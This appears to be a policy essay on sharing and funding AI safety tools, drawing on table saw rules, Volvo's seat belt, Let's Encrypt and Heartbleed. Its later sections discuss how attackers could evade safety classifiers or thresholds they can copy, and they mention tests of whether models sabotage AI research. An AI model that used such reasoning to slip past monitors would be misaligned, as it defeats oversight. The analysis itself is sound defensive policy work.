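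In September 2025 the FTC listed the proposed table saw rule among rules that harm competition, arguing that a sole patent holder controlled the technology. The National Consumers League, which campaigns for the rule, replied in *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* that the requirement was technology neutral. The CPSC, by then led by acting chairman Feldman, withdrew the proposal on 29 September, and the United States still has no such rule. To try again, the agency would have to publish a new proposal, according to the Federal Register (2025).

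The CPSC now says that it prevented a table saw monopoly. If its earlier estimates were right, it did so in an expensive way, because even a royalty of $27 million a year is small compared with a net benefit of $1.1 billion. But those estimates are uncertain. More than two-thirds of the injury cost is pain and suffering, valued from jury awards. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 suggested that saws with the newer guards were about seven times safer than older ones. If so, the net benefit could be close to zero.

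The CPSC would have done better to make the rule conditional on licences for every patent a rival needed, at a published maximum price. SawStop would have had to agree, because the CPSC has no power to license patents or control prices. SawStop's position is also weakening over time. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some of SawStop's patents have expired and that Altendorf and Felder sell saws with other safety systems.

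### What Volvo did with its seat belt patent

People often contrast such cases with Volvo, which is said to have given away its patent on the three-point seat belt in 1959, though the evidence supports a more limited version of that story. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a belt that crosses the chest and hips and can be fastened low beside the seat with one hand. The Swedish patent application dates from August 1958, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA). Volvo began selling cars with the belt in Nordic countries in 1959.

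Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says the company "immediately" made the patent available to all car makers, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to put the decision around 1963, when every Volvo had the belt. Volvo did not abandon the patent, since it received the American one in 1962. It most likely kept the patent and let competitors use the design for free. But the accounts of this come from the company or were written much later, and they don't give the terms. Truth or Fiction traced a popular quotation about the belt having more value as a free life-saving tool to a 2013 article.

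Volvo also built on other people's work. An American three-point belt already existed, though its straps formed a less effective shape. Engineers at Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, had developed a diagonal belt after dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. Vattenfall says Volvo's 1959 belt was based on this research, and the abstract of *The Seat Belt*, a history of the Swedish work, also links the research to the three-point design.

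Making the design free was not enough to get drivers to wear seat belts. Germany required belts in new cars only from 1974, and the share of people wearing them rose from about 60% to over 90% after fines began in 1984. But Volvo, the main patent holder, had already opened its design by the time governments made belts compulsory, so the laws gave it no new power over its rivals. SawStop, by contrast, asked for the law first and offered its patent only in return.

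The two companies' businesses also differed. Volvo sold cars and could profit from a reputation for safety even if every competitor had the same belt, whereas SawStop had little to set its saws apart except the brake. A frontier developer that publishes a safety method is more like Volvo, and a company that sells only safety tools is more like SawStop.

### What a website certificate does

A safety requirement can also be expensive when nobody holds a patent on it. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser encrypts the connection with a key the site supplies, and it must verify that the key comes from the bank and not from an impostor. It does this using a certificate, which states that the key belongs to whoever controls a particular domain name. A certificate authority signs the certificate, and browsers accept signatures only from authorities on their approved lists.

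Before 2015, a basic website certificate typically cost from $10 to more than $100 a year, and one that covered all of a site's subdomains could cost several hundred. The site's owner also had to create a key, fill in a form, answer an email, install the certificate and repeat the work when it expired. StartCom gave basic certificates away but charged about $25 to cancel one, which became a problem in 2014 when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their keys.

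Staff of Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan set up a non-profit authority, Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing and has no staff checking individual requests. Software on the website's server deals with it through a protocol called ACME:

1. The software creates an account key and registers it with Let's Encrypt.
2. It requests a certificate for example.org.
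3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token.
4. The software puts a file with the token and a fingerprint of the account key at an agreed address on example.org. It can instead add a record to the domain's entry in the internet's address system.
5. Let's Encrypt looks for the file from several places on the internet, so an attacker who has diverted traffic in one place can't easily deceive it.
6. The software sends the website's public key, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate. The software installs it and repeats the process before it expires, normally after 90 days.

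The check works because only someone who controls the site could have put the file there. It doesn't test whether the site is honest, so fraudsters can get certificates too.

Josh Aas and colleagues, who built the service, reported in 2019 that it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by that January. It had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined. Its budget that year was less than $4 million, or under two cents per domain name. By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million certificates a day.

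### Free certificates and browser warnings

About 40% of the pages that Firefox users opened were encrypted in late 2015, about half in early 2017 and about 80% by 2020. The share has changed little since then. Google's figures for Chrome are higher, at 95% or more.

Let's Encrypt was not responsible for all of this rise, because browser makers were also pressing websites to encrypt. In January 2017 Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The share had already risen by about ten percentage points before the first labels, but some of that increase came from large sites that could always afford certificates.

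The number of small sites using free certificates is a better measure of the certificates' effect than page views, since a few huge sites account for so many views. A 2017 study by Aertsen and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt was succeeding at the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year. Companies that host many small sites could switch on encryption for all of them without asking each owner to pay. WordPress.com did so in 2016, before the warnings.

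The warnings probably explain more of the later rise, but they would have been much harder to justify without free certificates. At $20 a year each, certificates for 100 million small sites would have cost $2 billion a year. Like the costly rules in the fixed-cost model, Chrome's label would then have imposed a cost that small sites were least able to pay.

Automation also made stricter rules affordable. Since March 2026, new certificates have been limited to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. At that point, a person renewing by hand would have to do it about eight times a year, but software does it at almost no extra cost. This is the ratchet effect from Puller's model, except that automation removes most of the harm to small competitors.

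Commercial authorities lost share but survived. The survey company W3Techs estimated that about 60% of websites used Let's Encrypt in 2025. Comodo, a large seller, tried to register "Let's Encrypt" as a trademark and gave up in 2016. Symantec sold its certificate business in 2017, but mainly because Google had decided to stop trusting its certificates after Symantec's careless checks. The remaining sellers earn money from support, management software and certificates that also confirm a company's legal identity.

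In 2019, the Internet Engineering Task Force published ACME as an open standard, which also made it easier for the sellers' customers to switch providers. Several of Let's Encrypt's competitors now support ACME, and a website can often switch by changing a few settings. This keeps websites from depending too heavily on Let's Encrypt, which found in 2020 that a bug had affected about three million of its certificates.

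### Which AI safety tasks resemble certificates

Let's Encrypt succeeded because software could do the whole check, donors and sponsors shared a small budget, and browsers accepted its certificates. Of these, browser acceptance needed the most help from an incumbent. IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates from 2015, years before every major browser and operating system trusted Let's Encrypt directly. Without IdenTrust's backing, the free certificates would have triggered warnings.

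| AI safety task | Could software do it all? | Could developers share the cost? | Would others accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a public test | Yes | Yes | Usually, if someone independent runs it |
| Checking that a downloaded model is the one someone tested | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes, at very little cost | Probably |
| Checking that a report contains the required items | Mostly | Yes | If the regulator approves the format |
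| Testing for help with biological weapons | Partly | Yes, but with restricted access | Only from a trusted tester |
| Judging whether monitoring would catch a deceptive model | No | Partly | Depends on the auditor's reputation |

The second task is the closest match. Customers can already use free model-signing tools to confirm that nobody has altered an open-weight model since it was tested. Customers of a closed model don't have the parameters, so they would need an auditor or special hardware to confirm which model is running.

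Web certificates and AI safety tests differ most in who decides what proof to accept. A few browser makers could decide for nearly the whole web, and they wanted more encryption and didn't depend on certificate sales for income. The nearest equivalents in AI are the cloud companies through which businesses buy models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could agree to accept the same free test results from every developer, but they also sell their own models and have invested in some of the leading AI labs. A regulator or a group of large customers would be more neutral.

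### Do patents on AI safety methods matter?

Patents seem to matter much less in AI safety than they did for table saws. Researchers published many of the basic methods, including training models with human feedback, in freely available papers. Publication normally stops others from patenting the same idea later, though it doesn't cancel an application the inventor has already filed. Google holds American patents on the transformer, the design behind most language models, but has not used them to shut out competitors.

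American courts also limit software patents. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and in 2025 an appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to new data. The patent office has since become more receptive to some AI patent applications, including one from DeepMind on training methods, so these limits could weaken.

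Infringement of a safety patent can be hard to detect. SawStop could buy a Bosch saw and take it apart, but an AI developer can't inspect a classifier that runs on a rival's servers, and may never learn that the rival copied its method. Patents also take about two years to obtain, by which time the method may be out of date. Secrecy is cheaper and starts at once, which helps explain why Anthropic redacted METR's assessment.

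AI developers can protect secrets more easily than they can keep skilled staff. California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees may not take confidential documents, but they keep their judgement about what a worrying test result looks like, so a rival that hires them gets some of the experience it couldn't have licensed. This shortens a large developer's advantage, though a start-up may be unable to match the salaries that large developers pay.

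Patents could become more important if a law required one particular method, as could plausibly happen with labels on AI-generated images and text. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark such content so that machines can recognise it, and one detector can check every company's output only if the companies use compatible marks. If regulators chose a patented mark, the patent's owner would gain the kind of power that saw makers feared. Google released the code for its text watermark, SynthID, in 2024, but free code doesn't always come with clear permission to use the patents behind it. The Apache licence grants that permission expressly, while the shorter MIT licence, which covers Inspect and Petri, doesn't mention patents. Before a regulator finalises a rule requiring a tool, it should get a written promise covering all the patents the tool's users need.

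## Which safety components should be held in common

A regulator can demand patent promises for tools that every developer needs, but it shouldn't want all safety work to become public. Publishing a test's questions can make its scores meaningless, and publishing laboratory notes on a pathogen could get people killed. Five questions help decide what developers should share, and with whom:

- Copying: does a copy cost little once someone has made the original?
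- Attack: would publication help attackers?
- Measurement: would publication spoil a test or a check?
- Dependence: would it do harm if everyone relied on the same one?
- Upkeep: who pays to keep it working?

The main reason to share safety components is that they are cheap to copy, so sharing spares small developers the fixed cost of building their own. Access to a component should be limited when wider access would help attackers or spoil a measurement. Some shared components also need an alternative, so that developers don't depend on a single one, or a budget for upkeep, but neither need is a reason to keep them secret.

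### Open, vetted or private

| Component | Cheap to copy? | Helps attackers? | Spoils measurement? | Risk if all rely on one | Who could pay for upkeep | Best held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards texts | Yes | Rarely | No | An error reaches everyone | Standards body or government | Open |
| Evaluation harnesses | Yes | A little | No | One bug distorts everyone's scores | Public institute or foundation | Open |
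| Threat descriptions | Yes | Only if very detailed | No | Everyone misses the same danger | Governments and developers | Open |
| Audit methods | Yes, but auditors need training | Rarely | Only if they reveal which records the auditor will check | Auditors share blind spots | Accreditation body | Open |
| Compliance templates | Yes | No | No | Companies fill in boxes without thinking | Regulator | Open |
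| Incident records | Yes, once someone removes private details | Until developers fix the weakness | No | Little | Public reporting office | Vetted parties, then a public summary |
| Safety classifiers | Yes, but each developer has to run and adjust them | Yes, for practice | Rarely | One trick works everywhere | Developers jointly | Open for everyday moderation, vetted parties for weapons and cyberattacks |
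| Unfixed software flaws | Yes | Yes | If a test uses them | Little | Software makers and governments | Vetted parties until fixed |
| Hazardous biological data | Yes | Yes | If a test uses them | Little | Governments | Private |
| Live test items | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Developers train for one test | Neutral evaluator | Private |
| Detection thresholds | Yes, but each suits one system | Yes | No | One evasion works everywhere | Each developer | Private |

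Standards should be public so that companies can follow them and outsiders can criticise them. Harnesses should be open because people who use the code can find its bugs. A newcomer can learn from a threat description which dangers to test for without learning how to cause them, as with OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber risk. Published audit methods let customers compare auditors and help new firms learn the work. A free compliance form from the regulator reduces a small developer's legal bill and contains nothing useful to an attacker.

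Incident records are harder to share, because a report of a new way around a safeguard would help attackers until developers fixed the weakness, but other developers need the warning at once. AEI notes that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover incident reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that from January 2027 developers must report a critical incident to a state office within 72 hours. The office will start reporting anonymised, combined information in January 2028. It may share some reports with other government agencies, but the alert describes no duty to warn other developers. A start-up that needed a warning within a week could therefore wait a year and receive only combined information. American aviation has a better system. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, removes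 their names, alerts the people who can fix a hazard and adds many of the reports to a public database.

Vetted developers should also have access to classifiers that detect weapons and cyberattack content, but these shouldn't be public because attackers could use them to practice evading detection. Software makers and security teams need to know about unfixed flaws, but everyone else can be told once the flaws are fixed.

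Details about making a pathogen are as dangerous in a test as in a manual, so they should stay private. Test questions still in use should also stay private, as should detection thresholds, the scores at which a monitor flags an exchange. Attackers could use a threshold to learn how far they can go, while a rival with a different system would gain little from it. But private material doesn't all have to belong to large developers. A government laboratory could hold the biological data and test every developer's model on the same terms, which would protect the public without giving anyone a moat.

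### How a public test loses its value

Contamination happens when a model trains on the questions or answers of a test it later takes. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages and public code that can include the test.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much familiarity helps models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public Python projects. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what the software did. For example, a component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. A model that worked out its answers from scratch should have done about as well as before.

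| Model | Solved, original code | Solved, disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop isn't quite comparable, because it took only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination.

The disguise might have made the code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that familiarity explains much of the earlier drop, although a test of one model with only 19 solved problems could miss a modest effect. Familiarity includes some legitimate knowledge as well as memorised answers, just as a programmer who knows a famous piece of software finds its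 faults faster.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems.

Training on test questions, known as contamination, can make a weaker model outscore a better one. In an experiment reported in *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a tiny open model on 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on those questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%. A developer that keeps tests out of its training data could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

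Some public tests remain much more reliable. *GIM* (2026) compares 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of one test and finds almost the same ranking on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. It is worth checking whether public and private results differ before paying to keep a test secret.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways for answers to reach a model, and keeping test questions secret prevents only one. The model may still have been trained on the article behind a secret question, on reports of how a predicted event turned out, or on many questions of the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

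### Open tools with secret questions

A good compromise is to make the harness open and have a body that doesn't sell models keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, withholds only the live questions and scoring material. Its method and results are public, and a simplified harness and ten to twenty unused grammar examples per language are planned for release.

Anyone who relies on secret test questions has to trust the people who keep them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends that separate groups write the questions, run the test and report the results, and that developers be able to appeal against scoring errors. The organisers would also publish a hash of the questions beforehand, so anyone could later confirm that they hadn't changed.

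Outside experts should review the questions too, because secrecy can hide bad ones. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken. Outsiders can look for such faults in a public test, and a neutral body could allow similar checks by publishing its old questions whenever it replaced them.

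A secret question may also leak when a tester sends it to a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Testers have usually had to trust the developer's promise not to keep the question. They can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by downloading it and running it themselves.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried a technical solution. They used a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. Their method has four main steps:

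1. The developer and the tester each check a signed record of the software in the enclave.
2. Both approve the code that will run there, though each can hide parts of its own code if those parts can't send data out.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In the trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

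The protection was incomplete because some of Google's code was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it, and because Google's own service verified the enclave. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. Those are fixed costs, which Google can bear more easily than a start-up. A standard contract and code that reviewers had already approved would make the method much more useful to small developers.

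### Would developers stop inventing?

Opponents of sharing have a serious economic argument. If rivals can copy a safety method as soon as it works, its inventor pays the whole cost of developing it and gains no lead. Firms may then stop innovating, as in Puller's model.

Whether this happens depends on how the inventor benefits from the method. Suppose the method costs $2 million to develop and saves the inventor $3 million by preventing accidents with its own model. The inventor would develop it even if every rival copied it. If the method instead saved only $1 million in accidents but brought in another $2 million of profit while rivals lacked it, the inventor would develop it only if rivals could be kept from using it. A grant of slightly more than $1 million would then make the method worth developing even if it were shared.

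Companies release safety tools partly to gain credibility. Outsiders have little reason to believe a good result from a secret test that a developer runs on itself. Anthropic has handed its testing tool Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that people will see Petri's results as neutral and credible. AISI had already made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic still uses Petri on its own models and can now benefit from others' improvements.

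This evidence is limited because companies choose what to release. Petri generates new test conversations, so publishing its code doesn't reveal a fixed list of questions. Anthropic has not published its virology tasks or most of the evidence about its research speed. Its example supports opening general tools, but gives little evidence about whether developers would keep paying for expensive test items and attack data if they had to share them. Someone other than the developer should help pay for those.

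### What attackers learn from an open design

Security engineers have long warned against relying on secret designs. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how the system worked. Only the key should need to stay secret, because an army can change a key more easily than it can replace its whole system. Openness also lets friendly experts find weaknesses. When the American government chose a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it published 15 candidates and invited cryptographers around the world to attack them.

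The principle applies well to harnesses, to software that controls access to a model, and to the general design of a monitoring stack. A good monitoring stack still works after an attacker learns that it has two stages.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public, applies poorly to a safety classifier, which has no key to change. Suppose each reworded request has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. On a live service that closes the account after five attempts, an attacker has about a 5% chance of success. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test 300 versions unnoticed and has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. Developers can publish the general method and the share of attacks the classifier catches while keeping the trained classifier private.

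Detection thresholds have the same weakness. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split larger sums into deposits just below that amount. Congress made this a separate crime in 1986. AI developers can't count on such a law to stop an anonymous attacker.

Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't help with hazardous biological data, because the information itself is dangerous. Test items stay secret even when the answers are harmless, to keep the measurement valid.

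### Heartbleed

Making a tool open source doesn't fund its maintenance. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections for websites, email and many other services. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in an OpenSSL feature that keeps connections open. The feature lets one computer send a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim it was about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. The fix was little more than a check that the stated length fitted the message.

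Anyone could have read the faulty code during the two years before researchers found the mistake. Banks, governments and some of the world's richest technology companies relied on OpenSSL, but few of them paid for it. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, wrote that month in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that OpenSSL's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million a year in total. Stephen Henson was the only team member without another full-time job, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people.

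At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, $2,000 would have bought eight hours of work. ACM Queue estimated that it would have bought about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines.

| | Before Heartbleed | The first years after | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations and grants | About $2,000 a year | About $9,000 from the public in a week, then Linux Foundation funding | Sponsors, but not enough stable money to hire people |
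| Main earned income | Consulting and other contract work | Contract work | Just over 70 support contracts |
| Full-time staff | One | At least two more, with Linux Foundation money | Eight, including management and administration |

The Linux Foundation raised the new money from technology companies. According to OpenSSL (2023), the money paid for two people for three years and for a security audit. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that both people had started work by the following March. OpenSSL knew the grant was temporary and tried other sources of income. Since 2020 it has relied mainly on companies that pay for technical help or for support of old versions. OpenSSL reached the size Marquess had asked for only after a disaster and nine years.

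Support contracts are steadier than donations, but customers may not pay for the work the software most needs. Marquess wrote that before Heartbleed, nearly all contracts were for specific jobs and didn't cover basic work such as code review. About $100,000 of agreed work was also waiting because no qualified person had time to do it, so more customers would not have solved the problem without more staff.

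Shared AI tools have also had unnoticed faults. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a bug in a widely used open testing harness from the research group EleutherAI. The harness scored a mathematics test's own correct solutions at only about 70%. If the bug lowered models' scores by the same proportion, a model that solved 90% of the problems would have scored about 63%. Schaeffer and colleagues could find the bug because the code was open, and they worked with its developers to correct it. But some scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. For important decisions, testers should compare results from two independently written harnesses.

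### Who should pay for shared safety tools

Most of the funding ideas from 2025 and 2026 rely on governments, donors or the largest developers.

AISI, a public institute supported by the British government, pays for Inspect and gives it away. In the United States, Representative Obernolte's June 2026 draft would have funded the federal testing centre. A public institute doesn't need to make a profit, and it is well placed to hold dangerous test items. However, its priorities can change with the government, so users of a shared tool need some protection. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security.

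Foundations are less exposed to politics but more closely tied to their donors. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox back ROOST, and Anthropic chose Meridian Labs as Petri's new home. Donors also often prefer funding new projects to maintaining existing ones. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies including Amazon and Anthropic. It funds research, but someone still has to maintain any software the research produces. Let's Encrypt shows that donors and sponsors can support a vital service for years, at least when its budget is small.

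A levy makes the companies that profit most from AI pay every year. New York has enacted a narrow version, under which large frontier developers will pay proportionate charges to fund the state's new AI office, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The money pays for supervision, not free tools. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists broader options, including taxes on AI revenue and on tokens, without recommending one. Legislators would have to reserve part of the income from these general taxes for shared safety tools.

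Developers could also contribute computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that they devote a minimum share of it to transparent safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a model to ask where that share should come from. In the model, taking it from research on more capable systems delays new capabilities and so gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from the computing power that serves customers causes no delay. In both cases, small developers benefit only if they can use the results, so the transparency requirement matters as much as the size of the share.

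| Funding | Supporters | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | British government, Representative Obernolte | Secret and dangerous test items | Political changes |
| Foundation | ROOST's and Meridian's backers | Harnesses, everyday classifiers, review software | Donors leave or steer the work |
| Levy in money | New York's legislature and governor, for supervision | Regular maintenance | Legislators spend it elsewhere |
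| Levy in computing power | AI Futures Project | Large experiments | Developers keep the results |

The best arrangement is probably a levy that funds both a public institute to hold the secret items and a foundation to maintain the open code. Even a levy of 0.02% on each developer's annual revenue above $500 million would raise $20 million a year if that revenue totaled $100 billion. This is nearly three times ROOST's annual budget. A company with revenue of $510 million would owe only $2,000, so it would have little reason to stay below the threshold.

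The companies that pay for the tools shouldn't control them, so no donor or group of developers should have a majority on the foundation's board. Small developers should have seats even if they contribute nothing, since they depend most on the free tools. The foundation should set aside money for maintenance before it starts new projects, and hold at least a year's costs in reserve in case a large donor leaves. As a last resort, permissive licences let users copy the code and make their own versions, as Google and the OpenBSD project did with OpenSSL after Heartbleed.
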